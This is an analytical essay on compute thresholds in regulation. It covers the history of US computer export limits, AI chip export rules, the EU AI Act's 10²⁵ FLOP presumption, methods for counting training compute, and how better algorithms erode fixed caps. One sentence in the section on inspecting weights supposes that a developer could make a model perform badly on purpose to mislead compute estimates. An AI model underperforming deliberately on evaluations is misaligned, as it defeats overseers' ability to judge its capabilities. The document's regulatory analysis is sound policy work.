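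But the same laboratory estimated that clusters reached at most about a third of the performance of the best purpose-built parallel machines. Los Alamos officials told GAO that clusters were easier to build than to run, because without a vendor's software the operators had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand. Some problems also cannot be divided among a cluster's machines. In October 2001 a Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster does not provide capabilities comparable to those of a stand-alone machine, but in 2002 the State Department argued that clustering had made fast computers impossible to control effectively.

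In 2000 GAO called the controls ineffective because buyers could evade them by building clusters, but in 2002 it objected to the higher limit partly because countries that had struggled to build clusters could now buy high-performance computers instead. These positions are compatible if the limit slowed determined buyers without stopping them, as it probably did. A more basic fault was that the rule applied to single machines, while the dangerous calculation could run on many. A limit on training compute avoids this fault because it applies to the whole training run, however many machines share it.

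### Looking for a defensible limit

In 1995 the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned a study to decide where the limit should be. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart's *Building on the Basics* (1995) tested the premises on which any such control depends. Their method, which Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998) extended, requires three things to be true:

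- Some important military problems need fast computers, and without them people can solve these problems only badly or not at all.
- Some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to use such computers for these problems.
- Fast computers have features that make effective control possible.

The third premise sets a floor, because a limit below the performance of machines that anyone can buy is unenforceable. The limit also has a ceiling under the first premise, since it protects nothing if it is higher than the performance that important military problems need. In 1995 the floor was 4,000–5,000 MTOPS, and the study expected it to reach 7,000 by 1997. Many American military applications ran at about 7,000 MTOPS, and others at 10,000 or more. This left a little room between floor and ceiling, and the government set its new limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 at 7,000. No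 defensible limit would remain if the floor rose above the ceiling.

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart judged whether a machine was controllable by its computing power, its size, the price of its cheapest version, how easily a user could upgrade it, how many units the makers had sold, and whether dealers resold it. A room-sized machine that the maker installs is much easier to track than a small computer sold in a shop. They estimated that a model would become uncontrollable about two years after its release, when the first owners replaced their machines and the makers lost track of the old ones.

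GAO's 1998 report found no data behind the study's claim that machines below 7,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable, and only vague cut-offs for the individual factors. For instance, the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult could be anywhere from 200 to several thousand. GAO's inquiries suggested that tier 3 countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign makers without restrictions. The study had not properly examined the second premise either, because the government did not systematically collect information on how other countries used their computers. Its principal author acknowledged this gap, and the study recommended gathering the data.

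These are serious faults in the evidence, but the method still looks sound. It requires a government to say which dangerous task a limit is meant to prevent and whether anyone can enforce the limit. The later increases were mostly based only on whether the limit could be enforced. The Commerce Department approved 395 licences for fast computers in the fiscal year before the 1996 change and 42 two years later.

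Several experts suggested a limit that would adjust automatically. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed limits for supercomputers obsolete and proposed indexing them to the state of the art. One later version would have required an export licence for any machine fast enough to join the list of the world's 500 most powerful computers. Such a rule would never need updating, but it would control the fastest machines whether or not they were dangerous and stop controlling slower ones that were still dangerous. A government official raised the same objection to an index based on sales, saying it would have no basis in national security.

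### From supercomputers to AI chips

In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CTP with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which counts only additions and multiplications of numbers at least 64 bits long. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put the change into American rules. APP is measured in weighted teraflops, which are trillions of operations per second multiplied by a weight for the type of processor. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, the specialised kind in traditional supercomputers, and 0.3 for ordinary ones, so an ordinary machine has to be three times as fast to reach the same rating.

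The new formula described machines better, but the limit still had to rise as hardware improved, from 0.75 weighted teraflops in 2006 to 12.5 in 2016. Visual Compliance's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* describes the last of these increases. The president again had to send Congress a report on it, under a law passed when the limit was measured in MTOPS.

APP is of little use for AI, because developers mostly train models with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which APP ignores. When the United States began to restrict sales of AI chips to China in October 2022, it needed another measure. Compute Law Blog gives the formula for total processing performance (TPP):

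TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × the bit length of the numbers it operates on. MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can perform per second. The formula multiplies by 2 because each of these is a multiplication plus an addition. Nvidia's H200 chip performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, counting multiplications and additions separately, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. It performs half as many operations on 16-bit numbers, but each counts twice as much, so the TPP is the same.

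In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the chip limits and added a second measure, performance density, which is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The strictest control covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The density rule addresses the clustering of smaller chips. Three chips with a TPP of 1,600 each could together match one chip at the main limit, but if each measures 200 square millimetres, its density is 8 and it also needs a licence.

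Chip designers design chips to fall just below published limits. Nvidia designed its H20 for the Chinese market with a TPP of about 2,370, just under 2,400, one of the lower thresholds in the same rule.

A January 2025 rule set a threshold for the combined performance of chips. According to JD Supra, exporters in some transactions had to send the government a certification from the buyer before shipping chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) above 253 million, or about 16,000 H200s. The government has since rolled back the rule.

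In January 2026 the government relaxed its policy on China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) would now consider applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. MTOPS had left out memory bandwidth, among other things. The rule gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and AMD's published figures put the MI325X's TPP at about 20,900. As in 2000, officials set the limit just above a product that was already on its way to market.

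The exporter must meet further conditions, including a test by an independent laboratory in the United States before the chips leave, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Shipments of the same chips from other countries still face a presumption of refusal. On 31 May 2026 the bureau issued guidance on who counts as a restricted buyer. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the licence requirement follows companies with headquarters in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, even when a subsidiary elsewhere places the order. Applying the rule therefore requires checking who owns the buyer as well as testing the chip.

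### Too much and too little

As hardware improves, a fixed performance limit covers too many machines. If the United States had kept its limit at 195 MTOPS, by 1998 a company would have needed a licence to sell a good home computer abroad. A 195 MTOPS machine would have been no more useful for designing weapons than it was in 1992, but the rule would have covered millions of harmless machines.

Better algorithms have the opposite effect, making a fixed limit cover too few machines. Engineers use the Fourier transform to split a signal into its frequencies. For a signal of N points, the obvious method takes about N² steps, while the fast Fourier transform, which became widely known in 1965, takes about N × log₂N. With a million points, that is a trillion steps against about 20 million, so a computer 50,000 times slower can do the job in the same time with the faster method. A speed limit based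 on the obvious method would therefore miss machines fast enough to do the work.

Export officials mostly had to deal with ordinary computers becoming fast enough to exceed the limit, and they could respond by raising it. Rules based on training compute have a second problem as well, because better algorithms let developers train capable models with less computing. As chips get cheaper, more developers can afford to cross the threshold, including many whose models are no longer remarkable. Raising the threshold would spare them unnecessary duties, but it would also exempt more of the capable models trained with less computing.

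## Training compute as the legal trigger for AI models

AI laws set thresholds on the total FLOP a developer used to produce a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. A limit on a computer's performance is more like a speed limit, because it applies however long the owner runs the machine. The European Union's main threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, and the American rules mostly use 10²⁶.

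### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers wanted extra duties to apply only to the most capable models, but nobody can list in advance everything that makes a model capable. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe training compute as an imperfect proxy for capability, but the most suitable one at present.

One advantage of a compute threshold is that it can apply before training, because a developer has to reserve thousands of chips for a large run and so knows roughly how much computing it will take. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that developers can be reasonably certain of the amount between a few days and two weeks before the main run starts. But the regulator learns little about the risk from a notice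 sent then, because the model does not exist yet.

Training compute also leaves evidence outside the company, in electricity use and in the records of firms that rent out chips. A regulator can examine this evidence without seeing the developer's data or methods. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold does not affect universities and small firms. Erben and colleagues put the cost of training with 10²⁵ FLOP at about $7 million.

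Training compute can serve as a trigger because it is related to what models can do. In Erben and colleagues' data on 231 language models, larger training runs generally produced better predictions of the next piece of text. Compute also gives a rough forecast of average scores across many tasks, but it is a poor guide to any single task. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose early versions could barely add or multiply until performance rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress. Either way, a regulator who knows only that a model was trained with a lot of compute can expect it to be strong, but cannot tell whether it has a particular dangerous skill.

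### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets two levels of duty for developers of general-purpose models. All of them must document their models and respect copyright law. Those with models "with systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

A model belongs in the upper class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have them when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

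The compute threshold therefore puts the burden of proof on the developer. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, for instance by submitting test results. It cannot rely on safeguards it has added, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission also expects the level of ability that counts as high-impact to change as models improve, so a level that qualifies in one year may not qualify a few years later.

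The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts)
- the size and quality of the training data
- the compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- results in tests of capability, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
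- its reach, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end-users

Under Article 51(3), the Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure by a delegated act, which is faster than passing a new law, to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. It had not done so when it published the guidelines in July 2025. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the threshold. Under the guidelines' timetable, the Commission could impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, from 2 August 2026.

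The threshold for the lower class appears only in the guidelines, which are not binding. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The draft guidelines had proposed 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final versions. The Commission says it dropped the smaller models from its examples because academic and non-profit groups had trained them for research. It also allows exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP, and a versatile model trained with less than 10²³ can be.

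### The American thresholds

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first rule to use a compute threshold. It required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. It set a lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, where a smaller model might be dangerous. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

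| Rule | Models covered | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological data | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California, Senate Bill 1047 | Above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in compute | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Above 10²⁶ operations | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ operations | Takes effect in January 2027 |

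The cost condition in the vetoed California bill would have been the harder of its two tests to meet. If 10²⁵ FLOP cost $7 million, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues report that computing gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.35 a year, so the condition would have exempted larger and larger models.

California's current law drops that condition and instead places its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Its count of training compute includes later fine-tuning (further training on more specialised data) and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its own attempts. A state department must advise each year on whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The European Commission can start such a change itself.

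### Counting one training run

The Commission accepts two methods of counting. The first starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the utilisation, the fraction of that peak the chips achieve.

Suppose a developer runs 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 60 days. This is the number of chips that Meta used to train its model Llama 3.1 405B. Each chip can perform 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If utilisation is 40%, then

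C = 16,384 × 5,184,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The run passes the European threshold on the eighteenth day and ends at a third of the American one.

Utilisation is the least certain number. It is usually between 20% and 60%, so an outsider who knew only the chips and the training dates could estimate total training compute at between 1.7 × 10²⁵ and 5.0 × 10²⁵ operations.

The second method starts from the model. Training text comes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To process one token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working backwards to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much, which makes six operations in all. With P parameters and D tokens,

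C ≈ 6 × P × D.

For Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, this formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A more detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, about 7% more.

The two methods agree less well with each other. Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They recommend that developers report both figures and that the regulator use the geometric mean. The Commission asks for only one figure, accurate to within 30% in the developer's best judgement. A developer could therefore honestly report 8 × 10²⁴ for a run that took 1.04 × 10²⁵ and stay under the threshold by mistake.

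### What belongs in the total

The formulas give similar results only when everyone agrees on which operations to count. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues would count only operations that adjust the final model's parameters or depend on the model's current state.

| Type of computing | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
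|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Counted, including rejected samples | Not counted if other models could reuse the data |
| Generating public synthetic data | Not counted | Not counted |
| Failed experiments | Not counted | Not counted |
| Training a separate "teacher" model | Not counted | Not counted |
| Building one model from ten existing ones | All ten counted | Only the largest counted |

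Synthetic data is text or other material that a model has generated for use in training. The Commission excludes public synthetic data from the compute total because a developer may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. A developer that uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate data can therefore remove that amount from its total by publishing the data. Erben and colleagues would avoid this problem by excluding all reusable data, but the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count.

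The two rules in the last row can give totals that differ by a factor of ten. If a developer combines ten models that each took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the total is 10²⁶ under the Commission's rule and 10²⁵ under the rule Erben and colleagues propose. They argue that combining models mostly pools abilities the models already have, but admit a developer could exploit their rule by hiding compute in many slightly smaller models.

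Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher", is a simpler way to keep the total low under the rules on teacher models. A company could spend 10²⁶ FLOP on a teacher and release a student whose own count is below 10²⁵. The student would not face the European presumption, although much of its ability came from the larger run. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million.

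A chip can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The American chip rules correct for this, but the Commission counts every operation equally, so the 60-day run above would total 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations at 8 bits, on the same chips and at the same utilisation. Erben and colleagues defend equal counting, arguing that precision only marginally affects a model's ability when the number of operations is the same.

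That defence is less certain for experimental models with one-bit weights, which replace most multiplications with simple additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the factor of 6 in the formula might fall to 0.16 for these models, but they derive this from energy use rather than the number of operations. American rules cover "integer or floating-point operations", while the European text mentions only floating-point operations, so a developer who moved much of its training to integer arithmetic might argue that this part fell outside the European count.

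In reinforcement learning, most of the computing can happen outside the step that adjusts the model. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move and about 10¹¹ to learn from it. A count limited to the learning step would have missed more than 99% of the work. Both sets of rules would include the search for moves, but Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for it. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its model R1 on the post-training that improved its reasoning, so an important step could come close to qualifying for this exemption.

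The count also depends on who does the training. If the original developer continues to train a model, the Commission adds the new compute to the old total. If another company does, it normally becomes responsible as a provider only when its own training uses more than a third of the original compute. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that if the company cannot know or estimate the original figure, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same figures.

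R1's post-training used about a quarter as much compute as the training before it. An outside company doing the same work would have stayed below the one-third criterion and would normally not have become a provider. Because the rule is proportional, it also allows larger modifications as models grow. A company could use 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, thirty times the European threshold, to modify a model that took 10²⁷ FLOP to train without meeting the criterion.

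### What the weights reveal

An inspector cannot calculate a model's training compute from its weights file alone. The inspector can count the parameters in the file, but the calculation also requires the number of training tokens, which the file does not contain.

Two of the Commission's examples show that parameter count can be a misleading guide to training compute. One language model has 3.8 billion parameters and used 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train on 3.3 trillion tokens. Another has only 600 million parameters but used 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to train on 36 trillion tokens. The 10²³ FLOP threshold for general-purpose models falls between these totals, so an inspector who judged by size would put both models on the wrong side of it.

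The inspector could also run the model and estimate its training compute from its performance, since more compute usually means better predictions. Erben and colleagues propose this for spot checks, and for finding models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. But such a model might have had hidden compute, better data, a more efficient algorithm or a strong teacher model. A developer could also make a model perform badly on purpose. The method can justify further questions, but its estimates are not precise enough to enforce a threshold.

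The IAEA classifies a cylinder of uranium by its enrichment, which an instrument can measure, rather than by the separative work used to produce it. Separative work is the nearest nuclear equivalent of training FLOP. If a sample contains 19.75% uranium-235, an inspector cannot tell from the enrichment alone whether a plant enriched natural uranium to that level or diluted weapon-grade uranium, but the safeguards rules are the same in either case. AI law has to use training compute because there is no comparable measurement of the finished model.

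An inspector therefore needs records to check compute. She can compare estimates based on the hardware, the parameter count and the electricity the data centre used. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold between the estimates as evidence that a developer has broken the rules. That margin is wide, and a developer who falsifies all the records consistently would show no gap.

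Cloud companies could confirm how many chips a customer rented and for how long. This check works less well when the developer owns the data centre or splits the work among several suppliers. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, where a European regulator cannot easily reach them.

Finding an undeclared training run is harder. The revoked American order required companies to report computing clusters with a theoretical speed above 10²⁰ FLOP per second. At full speed, such a cluster would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in 28 hours and 10²⁶ in less than twelve days. A regulator could use a register of these clusters to decide where to look, but the owners also use them for ordinary work, so their existence proves nothing about a particular model.

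### Compute as a first filter

Most supporters of compute thresholds want to use them only to decide which models deserve a closer look. Pistillo and colleagues call a threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and say it needs a mechanism for updating. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes compute as at best an initial filter and cites a 2024 paper by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler. Heim also co-wrote the Pistillo article and the Joint Research Centre study, so these works are less independent of one another than they appear.

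The argument for using compute as a filter is that checking it takes much less work than testing a model. The Forum points out that a filter can fail in two ways, by sending evaluators harmless large models or by missing dangerous small ones. The first error wastes some of a regulator's time, while the second may leave a dangerous model unchecked. This favours a low threshold, but a regulator with few staff cannot examine hundreds of models properly.

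For that reason Erben and colleagues recommended raising the European threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, with the aim of covering only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10²⁵ between August 2025 and August 2026 ran from 25 to 2,007, a range too wide for planning. But they reported that the compute used for leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, and at that rate a tenfold increase in the threshold would last only about a year and a half.

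Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, criticized compute thresholds in a 2024 paper, arguing mainly that compute is becoming a less reliable guide to ability because smaller models often outperform larger ones. Erben and colleagues reply that the Commission can designate a dangerous small model without changing the threshold. This is true, but the Commission must first learn that the model exists and is dangerous, and a developer below the threshold has no duty to notify it. Designation therefore works best for models that are already well known.

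Hooker also objects that neither 10²⁵ nor 10²⁶ has a clear scientific basis. Erben and colleagues respond that a threshold can be set to capture a chosen number of leading models. That gives a regulator a workable method, and it fits the AI Act, whose definition compares each model with the most advanced ones. But it doesn't justify treating only the models within that number as dangerous. The proposal to control the world's 500 fastest computers had the same weakness.

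Their reply to her complaint about measurement is stronger. Counting chips and hours works for any model design, so a regulator does not need a new formula for each new technique. Regulators can settle the remaining disagreements about synthetic data and merged models by choosing a rule and publishing it.

Her hardest objection is that training compute misses some sources of capability. Better data can make a model more capable without more training compute. A user can also get better answers by letting a finished model work longer on a problem, or by having it produce many answers and choosing the best. Erben and colleagues consider this extra computing outside the scope of a threshold for developers because it happens after training. That is reasonable for dividing legal duties among companies, but it leaves out part of the danger, since two people with the same model may have quite different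 abilities depending on how much computing they can afford.

Erben and colleagues also point out that compute thresholds would fail altogether if companies stopped training larger base models and instead improved existing ones with post-training that uses little compute, because abilities would rise while total training compute stayed almost the same. In 2025 they saw no sign of this. They were more worried about sudden improvements in algorithms, and recommended reviewing the European threshold twice a year.

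## How better algorithms move a fixed compute threshold

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 and released a small model, gpt-oss-20b, in 2025. The two took about the same training compute, but the newer one does substantially better on MMLU, an exam with questions on subjects from science to law. The comparison comes from *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Almost any compute threshold would put both models on the same side. Drift is the change over time in how dangerous an item exactly at a fixed threshold is, and for compute thresholds it has so far been upward.

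A fixed compute threshold comes to allow more capable models mainly because algorithmic efficiency rises, so developers need less compute to reach a given level of performance. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write this as p = f(b), where b is the compute budget, p is the model's performance and f represents current training methods. As f improves, the same budget produces a better model, and the same performance takes a smaller budget. Researchers usually report the reduction in budget as a yearly factor, g. If g is 3, developers next year will need a third of this year's compute for the same performance. The term "algorithmic efficiency" is slightly misleading, because the estimates also include gains from better training data.

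### Measuring the rate

The measurement is simplest in image recognition, where researchers have used the same set of photographs, ImageNet, for many years. Pilz and colleagues report that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark program from 2012, fell by 97.7%, or 44-fold, between 2012 and 2019, which gives a g of about 1.7. A study that continued to 2022 found that this requirement halved every nine months, for a g of 2.5. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for that halving time as 4 to 25 months, which corresponds to a g between 1.4 and 8.

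Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard bodies of text and fitted a formula that separates the effect of more compute from that of better methods. They found that the compute needed for a given quality of prediction halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Eight months gives g = 2^(12/8) = 2.8, usually rounded to 3, and the interval for g is 1.8 to 5.3. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first large training run, and is best read as a description of past progress rather than a forecast.

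A second study had to deal with the fact that tests wear out. Within a year or two the best models get nearly everything right, and the test no longer separates them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of ability, and then related each model's ability C to its training compute F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

A model's ability can be modelled as k ln(C) + b, where C is training compute, k is how much ability rises with compute when the methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within one generation, Meta trained models of several sizes with the same algorithms and data, so differences in ability should come from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a fixed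 ability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

That result is very sensitive to k, because k is in the denominator of an exponent. The same yearly rise in b gives a g of 4.4 for Llama 2, where k was 0.20, and almost 12 for Llama 3.1, where k was 0.12. In the full calculation, b also changes with k, and g ranges from 1 to 50 across the three families when statistical error is included. Ho and his co-authors could not explain why the Llama 3.1 result was so different, and they trusted it less.

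The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants states to halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method on models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several score levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests, the author drew a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed to reach a given level fell by a median of 16-fold a year. An average using weights the author chose was 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title. The author's estimate was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

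The trend varies widely by score. The compute needed to score 50 fell about twofold a year, while the compute needed to score 45 fell 30,000-fold. The second figure is not a real rate of discovery, because xAI's Grok 3, the first model to reach 45, used an enormous amount of compute, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with perhaps a tenth as much.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the 2025 study, objected that models that used excessive compute, such as Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, accounted for the whole result. The post's author removed both and still got a median of 16, with a weighted average of 44. Shah conceded the point and agreed that 3 is too low for catching up with an earlier frontier, but he still thought the method overestimated progress, partly because developers increasingly train their models to do well on the tests. Asked how much less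 compute a developer would need a year later to match a DeepSeek model of September 2025, the post's author forecast 20 times less and Shah about 13 times less.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.8–5.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Leading models on 38 tests | 6 | 1–50 |
| MIRI, 2025 | Cheapest model at each score, 2023–2025 | 16 or 60 | 2–200 around a best guess of 20 |
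| Epoch AI, 2026 | Ho's judgement, including post-training | 10 | 2–50 |

Ho led the first two studies, so the first, second and fourth rows are not independent. He called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and said his guess might change with what he had eaten for breakfast.

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the gap exists because the two studies measured different things. MIRI measured how little compute a follower needs to match a model that already exists. The follower knows the result is possible, may know roughly how the leader achieved it, and can use the leader's model to generate training data. The 2025 study measured how fast the methods behind the leading models improve, and it excluded models that learned from stronger ones.

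Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Across the whole set, shared improvements in method cut the compute needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by a factor of 7.5, or roughly 3.5 a year. For the smallest model from a major developer that passed a fixed low score, the compute needed fell 50-fold in at most 26 months, or at least sixfold a year. With small developers included, it fell close to 8,000-fold. Compute for the smallest qualifying model can therefore fall much faster than the average, but that measure is sensitive to a single unusual model.

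Some of the difference arises because developers made large gains in post-training after 2023, which the 2024 study could not include. All the estimates also rely on poor data, since companies often keep their training compute secret and outsiders have to guess it. A formula that relates compute, ability and time can also give wrong results if its assumptions are wrong. One of Ho's papers assumed that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given moment. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this assumption might make the estimated rate of growth up to nine times slower.

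Treaty drafters should care most about the follower's rate, because a cap fails as soon as one developer can train a dangerous model under it, whatever the average developer can do. For an ability that no model has yet, the slower rate for leading methods is the better guide, because there is no stronger model to learn from.

### How long a fixed cap lasts

Suppose that a dangerous ability takes K FLOP to train today, that a treaty bans training above C FLOP, and that the need falls g-fold each year. After t years the need is K/gᵗ. The cap stops working when this equals C, and solving for t gives

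t = ln(K/C) / ln(g)

Nobody knows K for any ability that the parties might want to prevent, so the numbers below only illustrate the arithmetic. They assume that K is 100 times C. The parties could also keep the cap equally strict by dividing it by g every year, a yearly cut of 1 − 1/g. The last two columns show that cut and the level that a cap starting at 10²⁵ FLOP would reach after three years.

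| g | Years until the ability fits under a fixed cap | Yearly cut that keeps the cap's meaning | A 10²⁵ cap after three such cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 67% | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 6 | 2.6 | 83% | 4.6 × 10²² |
| 10 | 2.0 | 90% | 10²² |
| 16 | 1.7 | 94% | 2.4 × 10²¹ |
| 60 | 1.1 | 98% | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ |

A large safety margin lasts less time than its size suggests. Better algorithms make up for a tenfold lower compute cap in 2.1 years if their efficiency triples each year, but in only about seven months if it rises 60-fold. The margin also starts to shrink before the treaty takes effect. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that MIRI would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than today's leading models use, partly because it expects one to two years to pass before such an agreement takes effect. If efficiency rises 20-fold a year,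 as MIRI's other post suggests, a 100-fold margin would be gone in about eighteen months.

Treaty bodies do not usually work at that speed. The simplified procedure that added the Novichok agents to the chemical schedules took 600 days from proposal to entry into force. In that time, the compute needed for a fixed ability falls sixfold if g is 3 and 44-fold if g is 10. A treaty with a compute cap would therefore need to schedule cuts to the cap from the start, or have a body that can make them without asking every party.

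Repeated cuts would also make inspection harder. One Nvidia H100 chip, running at 40% of its peak speed, performs 10²² operations in about ten months. If g is 10, a cap of 10²⁵ would have to fall to that level in three years to stay equally strict, and inspectors would then have to find individual chips. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper, that control through compute would probably become infeasible at some point, for example if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

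The 1995 study behind the American computer export limits had the same problem in another form. Its approach worked only if the computers that could not be controlled were less powerful than those needed for dangerous uses. In the 1990s, officials mainly had to watch uncontrollable computers become more powerful. With AI training, cheaper chips increase the computing power that cannot be controlled, while better algorithms each year reduce the amount needed for dangerous uses.

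### Post-training, distillation and inference

Until about September 2024, most developers of language models spent around a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Then they found ways to teach models, during post-training, to reason through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, a model that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train needs only $20 million of pre-training. The estimate is rough, and the saving varies from test to test.

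OpenAI's GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet outperformed it on many useful tasks such as coding and search. A threshold set between the two would have caught the weaker model and missed the stronger one. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the leading models used less than three times its compute. Epoch expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more compute again, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon take up a large share of the budget. European and Californian rules include post-training in a model's total compute, but while post-training remains small, it adds little to that total even when it greatly improves the model.

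Distillation from a larger model can save even more compute. Ho's essay cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. The saving depends on someone having already trained the larger model. Under a cap, the larger models would be those trained before it took effect. MIRI's proposal would let people keep using these models, so any of them could serve as a teacher. Destroying them would not fully solve the problem because, as Barnett argues, a state could hardly prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

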